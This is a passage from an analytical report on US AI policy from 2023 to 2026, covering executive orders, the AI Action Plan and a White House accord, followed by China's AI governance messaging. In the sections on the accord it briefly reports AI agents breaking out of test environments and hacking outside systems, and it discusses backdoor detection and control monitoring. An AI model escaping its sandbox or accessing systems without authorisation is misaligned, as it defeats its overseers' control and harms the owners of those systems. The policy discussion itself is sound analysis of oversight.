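Biden also gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI, with guidance on "engaging with competitors". But he left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, so every deadline of 90 days or more fell to the next administration, including those for the strategy, the classified tests and the trial of two frontier models.

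### Revocation and Order 14179, January 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation was item (ggg) in section 2 of a broader order, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. The reporting duty under Order 14110 had lasted less than fifteen months, which illustrates how weak a safeguard is when it rests on an executive order alone.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179. Its one-sentence policy statement says the United States will "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). Biden's officials had also wanted to lead, but they wrote that success would depend partly on safeguards and international norms. Trump's order does not include that condition. It never uses the word "risk", and it uses "safe" only when giving the title of Biden's order.

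Executive Order 14179 seeks to prevent the loss of America's lead in AI, and it treats existing US AI policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" as the threat to that lead. Trump also objected to "ideological bias" in AI systems. The order does not dispute that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it does not weigh that risk.

Trump's order gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving dominance. It also told them to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify any actions that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. Read literally, "may be" sets a very low bar, because almost any safety requirement might slow development. The review also covered the 2024 memorandum, because Biden had issued it under Order 14110.

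### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, June 2025

Government testing continued after the review. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). But CAISI stayed within NIST, remained the industry's main contact in government for testing, and would still make voluntary agreements with developers.

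Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted a more reassuring view, that the institute's core mission continued under a new name.

The task lists partly support each side. In 2024 Biden had told the institute to assess risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", along with risks to human rights where appropriate. Lutnick kept the first three, called them "demonstrable risks", and left out autonomy and human rights. His list begins with "such as", so CAISI can still test for other risks, but an agency with a limited budget will tend to do what its secretary asks.

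Lutnick also gave CAISI new work on foreign AI. It would compare American and adversary systems, track international competition, and look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' models. Under Biden's memorandum, testers were supposed to look for malicious behaviour in frontier models generally before their release, whereas Lutnick described it as a hazard of using an adversary's products. CAISI also had to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is an unusual task for a testing body and could make foreign regulators trust its findings less.

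### The AI Action Plan, July 2025

In July 2025, the White House published the plan Trump had ordered, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In its introduction, science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks, and national security adviser Marco Rubio wrote that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They expected whoever had the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. On the opening page, Trump described the goal as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

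This explicitly frames AI development as a race, with a finish line, a winner and a prize. Kratsios and colleagues compared it to the space race, which the United States had won. The comparison leaves out the possibility of a catastrophe that would also ruin the winner. If the Soviet Union had reached the Moon first, Americans would have lost prestige and perhaps some military advantage, but an American landing could not have endangered the whole world.

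The plan's introduction addresses danger in the last of three principles that apply throughout the plan. It says the government must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology, and must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The introduction to the shorter web version, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page, still mentions the race but omits this principle.

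The plan has three pillars, with 30 headed subsections between them:

- **Innovation.** Agencies would repeal or revise rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and consider a state's AI regulation before giving it AI-related funding. They would encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and speed up the use of AI in government and the armed forces. NIST would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks.
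- **Infrastructure.** The government would exempt many data centres from lengthy environmental review, open federal land to them, expand the electricity grid and bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. This pillar also covers cybersecurity and planning for AI failures that might disrupt critical services.
- **International diplomacy and security.** The United States would export complete packages of American AI to its allies, tighten controls on selling chips and chip-making equipment to adversaries, and counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

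Biden had also wanted faster permits for data centres, better protection against espionage and wider military use of AI. But the Action Plan contains no counterpart to the reporting duty. The plan says Order 14110 had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which criticises what the order might lead to more than what it required.

### Interpretability, testing and biosecurity in the plan

Three of the 30 subsections cover topics close to catastrophic risk, and they are easy to miss among the language about winning. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text of the pillars in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

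The first covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, along with control and robustness. America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It recommends a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's agency for ambitious technology projects, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. It would also make interpretability and control priorities in the government's next research plan.

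The signatories at Bletchley had also observed how little anyone understands frontier models, and had concluded that such models could be dangerous. America's AI Action Plan instead says that unpredictability makes it hard to use AI in defence and other work "where lives are at stake", and that better understanding would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential". This is a competitive reason to fund safety research. The motive may not matter much if the research succeeds, because a method for detecting deception in a military system could also help a developer keep control of a frontier model. But it could affect what the programme studies. Researchers might make a system reliable enough for today's battlefield without learning how to control one much more capable than its operators.

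The second is on testing frontier models. The plan says that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI would lead the evaluations "in partnership with" developers. The plan accepts that American models could be dangerous, but part of its reason for studying them is that, because America leads, they are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The danger would come from misuse of an American model or from an adversary's later equivalent. The plan does not discuss a model that its own developer cannot control.

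The preview argument has some merit. If a rival will have a given capability within a year, a country that tests its own models gets up to a year's warning. But the argument also implies that adversaries will probably soon be able to build whatever American developers have built. A lead therefore gives the country time to prepare but doesn't remove the danger, and moving faster brings the dangerous capability forward for everyone.

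The third is on biosecurity. AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", and the plan would address this by controlling the physical materials. Any institution with federal research funding would have to order DNA from companies that check the sequences and verify their customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This is probably the plan's firmest measure against catastrophe, but it would fall on laboratories and DNA suppliers, with no comparable obligation for AI developers.

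The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, welcomed the sections on interpretability and evaluation, and thought all three recommended steps on interpretability were likely to be useful for frontier security. That seems fair for these subsections taken alone. They preserved research and some expertise that a later government, or one more worried about AI, could build on. But they mostly produce knowledge, and the plan does not say what officials should do if the findings are alarming.

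### Common dangers and adversaries' threats

Biosecurity is the clearest case in which America's AI Action Plan treats a danger as common to many countries. The plan calls it "essential to work with allies and partners" on getting other countries to adopt screening, but it mentions only friendly countries, although pathogens cross every border. It also treats failures of AI in critical services as a general problem, but as a domestic one for American agencies and companies to plan for.

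Most of the other dangers in the plan come from adversaries: censorship in Chinese models, backdoors in foreign software, theft of American technology, and military use of American chips. Officials would explore using location features on advanced chips to check that the chips had not reached countries of concern. The United States could also impose tariffs on allies that sold adversaries products it would not sell them itself.

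The plan also treats international governance mainly as part of this contest. It supports cooperation between like-minded nations, but objects that too many efforts in bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 have promoted "burdensome regulations" or fallen under the influence of Chinese companies. It proposes to "counter authoritarian influence" in response. Biden's officials had planned to talk to competitors about safety, but the plan does not propose this. It quotes Vance's warning against onerous regulation at the Paris summit, whose statement the United States refused to sign.

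America's AI Action Plan promotes open-weight models without weighing their benefits against the risk of misuse. It wants them to become global standards because that would have "geostrategic value". There are other good arguments for open models, including their use in academic research, which the plan mentions. But a terrorist or an adversary could download them too, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. The plan treats theft and misuse as serious threats elsewhere, yet it leaves the decision to release a model openly to the developer and tells the government to create "a supportive environment" for open models.

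The two texts answer the four questions very differently:

| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feared loss | Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, models that evade human control, and many everyday harms. Falling behind is a lesser worry. | Losing the race to rivals, chiefly China. Theft and misuse come second, and loss of control does not appear as a danger. |
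| Who bears it | Mostly Americans, though Biden also writes of "shared challenges" and of promoting safety with competitors. | The United States and its allies. Only biosecurity clearly calls for measures in other countries too. |
| Which aim yields | Speed yields a little. Companies must report, but need no permission to train or release a model. | Precaution yields wherever it would burden developers. It survives as research, voluntary testing and controls on others. |
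| Operative measures | Mandatory reports on models above 10^26 operations and on large clusters, testing guidelines, and federal tools for evaluating models. | Recommendations to repeal rules, speed up permits, tighten export controls, fund interpretability research, evaluate frontier models and require DNA screening. |

The order's measures had legal force while it lasted, whereas the plan recommends measures that agencies still had to carry out. Some of the plan's measures, such as the screening rule, might therefore be weaker in practice than they look in the table.

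### The Genesis Mission, November 2025

Trump's next large initiative put government resources behind the plan's section on science. Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers, research data and AI models on one platform. AI agents would use the platform to test hypotheses and automate research. The order also calls for a review of robotic laboratories in which AI could direct experiments. The Department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields including biotechnology and nuclear energy, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

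Trump justified the effort by citing "a race for global technology dominance" and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The order's security rules cover classified information, supply chains, cybersecurity and the vetting of users, and they protect the platform from outsiders. None of them deals with what an AI agent might do while directing experiments in a biology laboratory. The word "risk" appears only in the phrase "risk-based", which describes security measures. The president did not ask the Department of Energy for further safeguards, but its existing rules may fill some of the gap because it has long experience with dangerous research.

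The Genesis Mission order justifies the program mainly by its benefits to the United States. Its opening section says that the work will solve "the most challenging problems of this century", but the benefits it then lists are American security, energy dominance, productivity and strategic leadership. The order hardly makes the good case that faster research on energy or medicine would benefit people everywhere, regardless of any rivalry.

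### The order against state AI laws, December 2025

The federal government imposed no duty on frontier developers, so new rules came mainly from the states. The administration had said in the Action Plan that it would not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Less than five months later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

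An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used lawsuits and money:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to certain federal broadband funds, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider whether they could make grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or not enforcing them.

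Trump's stated objections have some merit. A start-up may struggle to comply with 50 different sets of rules, and a single national standard could well be simpler and safer. The order's main example of a bad law is a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the order does not distinguish such laws from laws about dangerous models. It calls for a national framework that protects children, copyrights and communities and prevents censorship. Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. That list of exceptions is open-ended, but it does not mention laws that protect against catastrophe.

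The order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the Constitution, whereas in 2023 the federal government had itself required developers to report. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could in principle revive something like Biden's reporting duty, or it could set a weak rule and prevent states from requiring more.

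### The legislative recommendations, March 2026

In the December order, Trump also told his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, which the White House published on 20 March 2026 as a "National Policy Framework". *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework, unlike the Action Plan and the orders that followed it, proposes that Congress pass laws.

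ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) lists the seven subjects as child protection, effects on communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, the workforce and federal preemption (overriding state law). Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) describes the purposes as encouraging innovation, promoting American AI dominance and preempting certain state laws. The administration did not want a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

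Catastrophic risk is not one of the framework's seven subjects. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists national security among the topics covered, alongside energy prices and AI-enabled scams. The framework would mostly protect American children, consumers, workers and artists, and none of its seven subjects is about harm that would fall on many countries at once.

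The framework creates no legal obligations, as ZwillGen notes, but it matters because it shows what the White House wanted in permanent law. Biden's reporting duty had shown that Washington could demand information from frontier developers without licensing them, and a statute could have kept the next president from revoking that duty. The administration instead asked Congress to limit the states. Later in 2026, however, Trump issued an order asking developers to share previews of powerful new models before release, as reported in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

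## Did US policy return to catastrophic risk after May 2026?

During 2026 the Trump administration began to treat the most capable American models as a possible danger in themselves. In June Trump told officials to measure how well such models can hack and to arrange early access to them. In September he and the heads of six companies signed an accord on keeping the models under control. Neither document is legally binding on developers, and Trump still put America's lead first when explaining his policy.

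### The order Trump called off in May

On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an executive order on advanced AI, saying he did not want to hinder the US lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June. The draft would have given the government 90 days of early access to the most capable models, and the revised order allows up to 30.

Officials seldom say outright which aim takes priority, but Trump cited the lead over China as his reason for stopping a precaution. The precaution returned within two weeks, at a third of its former size. Its return suggests that he thought frontier models posed enough danger to justify some delay, since he could have dropped the draft.

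### What the June order does

Trump signed the order without a livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The full text, in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with American leadership, which Trump attributes to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The first mention of danger is in the third sentence, which refers to "new national security considerations" that accompany more advanced capabilities. The order does not use the words "safety" or "catastrophe", and "risk" appears once, in "insider-risk", in a list of protections for developers who share their models.

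Most of the order is about defending computers. Trump gave the Department of War and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise the defence of their networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had the same 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. CISA was also to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and similar bodies get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury would set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found, and decide which patches to release first. AI companies and infrastructure operators could join the clearinghouse voluntarily.

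A model that finds flaws in software is useful to attackers and defenders alike, so it matters who gets it first. If a bank can use the model to patch its systems before criminals have anything as good, the bank may end up safer than it was before. The order's scheme for frontier models applies this idea in four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
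2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September could give officials access from 2 August. If the draft's 90 days ended at the same point, officials could have had access from 3 June.

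There is a reasonable case for the shorter period. The scheme is voluntary, so a company that fears losing three months to its competitors can stay out, and a month's access to a model is better for the government than none. A month may also be enough to run tests that officials have already designed, but it is a short time to discover dangers that nobody thought to test for. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could also offer only a week.

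The benchmark improves in one way on Biden's 2023 order, which counted the computing operations used to train a model. That number is easy to know in advance but is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The NSA's threshold would cover a small model with dangerous hacking abilities and exempt a large one without them. But because the benchmark measures only hacking, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or that deceived its own developers, would fall outside the scheme unless its hacking ability also met the threshold.

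This gap may be smaller in practice, because general-purpose models that are very good at one difficult task are often good at others. Officials with access to a model for cyber tests could also try to test it for other dangers. But the order makes their access subject to limits on use, so how much they learned would depend on what each developer agreed to.

The choice of agencies also suggests a focus on cybersecurity. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work on frontier models. NIST is only consulted, through the Commerce Department, although the AI Action Plan had given NIST's testing centre, CAISI, the lead on evaluations. Secrecy makes sense for cyber tests because publishing them could help attackers. But it also prevents other countries, which would share the harm from a dangerous American model, from seeing where the United States has set its threshold.

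Under Trump's order, nothing in the section on frontier models may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not stop Congress from creating a licence, and it does not mention compulsory reporting, which Biden had imposed. But the section gives officials no power to require reports either, and no instructions for what to do if a model turns out to be alarmingly capable. They could warn the developer and help to prepare the banks, but they could not use the order to delay the release.

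Another section directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". This measure targets misuse, and fits a criminal with a capable tool much better than an agent that breaks in without being told to. The order also makes all its measures subject to available funds, and has the White House budget office look for existing grants that could support work on finding software flaws.

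Trump's June order only partly returned to Biden's policy, although PPC Land calls it a "full circle" from the revocation of Biden's order 17 months earlier. Biden required companies to report on several dangers, while Trump invited them to cooperate on one. However, the June scheme could give officials the model itself before release, whereas Biden's order entitled them only to the results of the company's own tests.

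Trump also issued a national security memorandum in June, which a successor could withdraw as easily as the order.

### "Super Intelligence" in place of AI

On 29 September Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump also asked Congress to put the new term into law (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A definition was due within 60 days, by 28 November.

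The change removes a useful distinction. Many of the gravest warnings about loss of control concern only superintelligence in the researchers' narrower sense, but the federal term also covers software that schedules hospital appointments. A legislator who wanted to restrict only superintelligence in the narrower sense would need to define it from scratch or risk restricting the scheduling software too. The new term also makes official statements harder to interpret, because a promise to lead the world in "Super Intelligence" could mean building systems that surpass humanity or selling more chatbots.

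### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On the same day, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Trump published the accord on his social media platform as a two-page document, including one page for signatures.

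The text bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of it. The signatories start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then commit companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of controls and audits:

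1. **Internal controls.** Companies monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models" during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal checking team.** A team within the company makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
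3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer goes further than any of Trump's earlier main AI texts. The Action Plan had treated the unpredictability of AI as an obstacle to using it, and the June order had treated powerful models as tools that someone might misuse. Here the president endorsed the idea that an American company's model might do something its developer never intended. The commitment also applies during training. This matters because OpenAI's agents had broken out of test environments in July, and government access that starts a month before a release could easily come too late to prevent such an accident.

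The other three layers resemble a large company's accounting checks, with internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. This structure is sensible, but it tests whether controls work, not whether the model is safe enough to build. Suppose a company's main control is an alarm that goes off whenever a model tries to leave its test environment. If the alarm goes off every day, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works. The company would then have to fix the problem, but the accord sets no level of danger at which it must stop training or cancel a release. The company chooses its own auditor, the findings go to its board, and none of the four layers requires it to tell the government.

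The fourth layer, a committee of independent directors, may be the most valuable because it lets safety warnings bypass executives. Basu relates that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On that account, some people inside the company saw the danger, but executives did not act. However, directors answer to the company and its shareholders, so they have little reason to consider losses that would fall on everyone else.

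The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it similarly. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations". Opinions differ on how much that clause matters. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean the job was done.

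### Slowing down and staying ahead

The accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, although some of the pressure for a limit came from the industry. According to Free Press Journal, the White House meeting came after technology leaders suggested slowing frontier development to reduce the risk of losing control. Amodei was the most prominent of these leaders. Trump responded that morning that he would not "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He has also resisted calls for new safety rules.

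Self-policing is poorly suited to this problem because a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to those that don't. An executive can therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down while going as fast as possible. A government can solve this by setting the same limit for all companies in its territory, but it cannot limit foreign ones, so Trump's worry about China has some force. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States would lose part of its lead, and the danger might arise elsewhere a little later.

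The obvious way to reduce that worry is to seek a matching limit in China. Trump and Xi had agreed in September to hold talks on AI, but within days of the accord Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Trump rejected both slowing down alone and trying to slow down with China, although rivalry with China is a stronger argument against the first.

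### The Super Intelligence Force, October 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. He said its task was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The Force would also protect the interests and improve the lives "of all Americans". Trump did not mention dangerous models or the accord's four layers when describing its task.

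Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The members are senior and have access to the president, and an intelligence chief is well placed to learn what foreign developers are doing. But none of the named members runs an agency whose main job is testing AI models.

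Trump said the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The first three would be odd choices if the only aim were to defend networks, so the White House may also have wanted to reassure voters a month before the midterm elections.

### Has the government accepted the risk?

These events may mean that the administration now believes frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and is acting to prevent it, or that it is responding to cyberattacks and public worry while still putting the American lead first. Comparing the two new texts with Biden's order helps show which explanation fits better.

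| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers from frontier models | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that evade human control | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack in unintended ways |
| Models covered | At first, those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above the NSA's classified threshold for cyber capability | Frontier models of the companies that signed |
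| The developer's part | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give officials access for up to 30 days | Promises internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
| Who receives the findings | The Commerce Department | The NSA and other agencies, which share them with developers as appropriate | The company's own board |

The accord's wording supports the first reading. It mentions alignment, biosecurity and models that misbehave during training, which a government worried only about hackers would have had no need to include. The signatories also wrote of a positive future for "the American people and the world", whereas in June Trump had written only of threats to "our country". Still, the accord describes the danger in much milder terms than Anthropic, one of its signatories, used with investors. Basu reports that the company's leaked share prospectus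 warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The case that the government is acting on the risk is weaker. The June order gives specific agencies instructions with deadlines, but the instructions concern cybersecurity. The accord covers more kinds of danger but leaves all the work to the companies. In both texts, the government neither prohibits developers from doing anything nor requires them to tell it anything.

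The second reading therefore fits the evidence better, although its two motives explain different measures. The June order looks more like a response to what officials had learned about models' ability to hack than an attempt to calm voters, because a president who wanted to calm voters would hardly have signed it without a ceremony. The September accord looks more like an attempt to reassure the public, since Trump signed it at a table full of famous executives and published it himself, after months of news about AI systems breaking into places they should not have been. Some of its content is still serious, and it could make an accident less likely even if Trump adopted it to reassure people.

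Both motives are compatible with some precautions, as long as they reduce the US lead only slightly. The administration accepted a month of voluntary testing and a set of promises, but rejected the 90-day version, a general slowdown and safety work with China. Those choices are easier to explain if officials consider a catastrophe unlikely, or believe that falling behind China would be more dangerous, than if they think a catastrophe is likely and that delay would help prevent it.

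Congress would have to act to turn the voluntary measures into lasting duties. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). As of early December, these and other plans for regulating frontier AI were still proposals.

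## Does China say the same abroad and at home?

Chinese leaders describe AI's dangers in much the same words to foreign and domestic audiences, but talk about competition quite differently. Abroad, they present AI as a common good that no bloc should monopolise, while at home they tell officials and companies to master the core technologies and stop depending on foreign suppliers. Warnings about loss of control became more explicit between 2024 and 2026. The most explicit are in technical guidance and a Communist Party journal, not in diplomatic texts. None of these warnings requires a Chinese developer to hold back a model that people might lose control of.

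### The message to other governments

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme of Chinese-backed infrastructure, according to China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Two weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China calls AI governance a common task that "bears on the future of humanity". It asks developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and governments to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. Loss of control and misuse were also raised at Bletchley, but the Initiative covers each in only a few words and does not describe how a catastrophe might happen. It does not mention biological weapons, although the *Letter dated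 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), which accompanied the text to the UN Secretary-General, listed the treaty banning them among the related topics.

After describing the common risk, China argues that because AI affects everyone, all countries should help govern it and have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size or social system. It therefore opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. China does not name the United States, but the US had tightened its export controls on advanced chips the day before Xi spoke.

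The claim to a say in governance is sound, since people who would suffer from an accident have an interest in preventing it. That interest is a weaker reason for equal access. Governments, including China's, restrict access to plutonium because it is dangerous, and if frontier models are dangerous too, spreading the means to build them adds places where an accident could happen. China can reply that poor countries need AI for medicine, farming and schools, which is a good argument for sharing most AI but not the chips that train the largest models.

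Less than two years later China published a milder text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after America's AI Action Plan. The first seven of its 13 points cover opportunities, innovation, industry, infrastructure, open source, data and energy. The tenth, on safety, calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, emergency plans, and research to make AI easier to interpret. Some of these measures would help against loss of control, but the plan mentions only "controllability", not human control, terrorists or weapons.

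The complaint about blocs became milder too. The later text asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" but does not mention monopolies or coercion. China may have seen more to gain from sounding constructive while Washington was writing openly about winning a race. The text covers development instead, asking leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets for poorer ones. This suits the many governments that put access to AI first at the UN, where China had already led a resolution on building AI capacity.

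### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In the 2023 Initiative, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI. At the Shanghai conference in 2025, Premier Li Qiang instead proposed a new body, as Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* reported. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of that body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is based in Shanghai and independent of the UN, although its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

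China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders, and describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. But Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, and said that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern AI.

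WAICO's practical work will probably be mostly about development. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. In *China's Three Paths to Leading Global AI Governance*, an article for the Party newspaper People's Daily, Chen Zhimin (2026) expects WAICO to coordinate development strategies, rules and technical standards, and to support joint research. China has also set up regional AI centres with the BRICS countries, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and South-East Asia, and plans others for the Arab League, Africa and Latin America.

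None of this involves inspecting or limiting frontier models, and WAICO would be badly placed to do either because China is the only named founder with a leading frontier developer. WAICO could still help reduce the shared risk if it spread good testing standards to countries that will use Chinese models. It would also give those countries a reason to adopt Chinese standards, and China could want both outcomes.

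### The message to officials and companies

China's domestic plans have treated AI as a contest since at least July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set out to build a first-mover advantage. Its goal was for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Xinhua put the industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, so China reached that target five years early if Xinhua and the plan define the industry the same way. The plan also called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, a phrase that Chinese officials still use.

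In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI Plus initiative, which focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. Officials are to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare and government. The target is for more than 70% of the relevant users to have new-generation smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. In a paragraph on safety, the State Council calls for protection against opaque models, made-up answers and algorithmic discrimination, as well as monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The paragraph does not mention AI escaping human control.

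A country that aims for 90% AI adoption is still competing, though perhaps not to build superintelligence first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress to both government policy and constraints on the industry. Those constraints make it hard to infer what Beijing wants, because a government short of advanced chips would emphasize applications even if it would rather lead at the frontier.

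The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts more weight on the technology itself. In its October 2025 proposals for the plan, the Party's Central Committee called for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software and other core technologies. It also wanted China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. In Chen Zhimin's summary, China will speed up work on AI theory and core technology and develop models, chips and cloud platforms together. The Central Committee included a sentence on strengthening governance through laws, policies and ethical rules.

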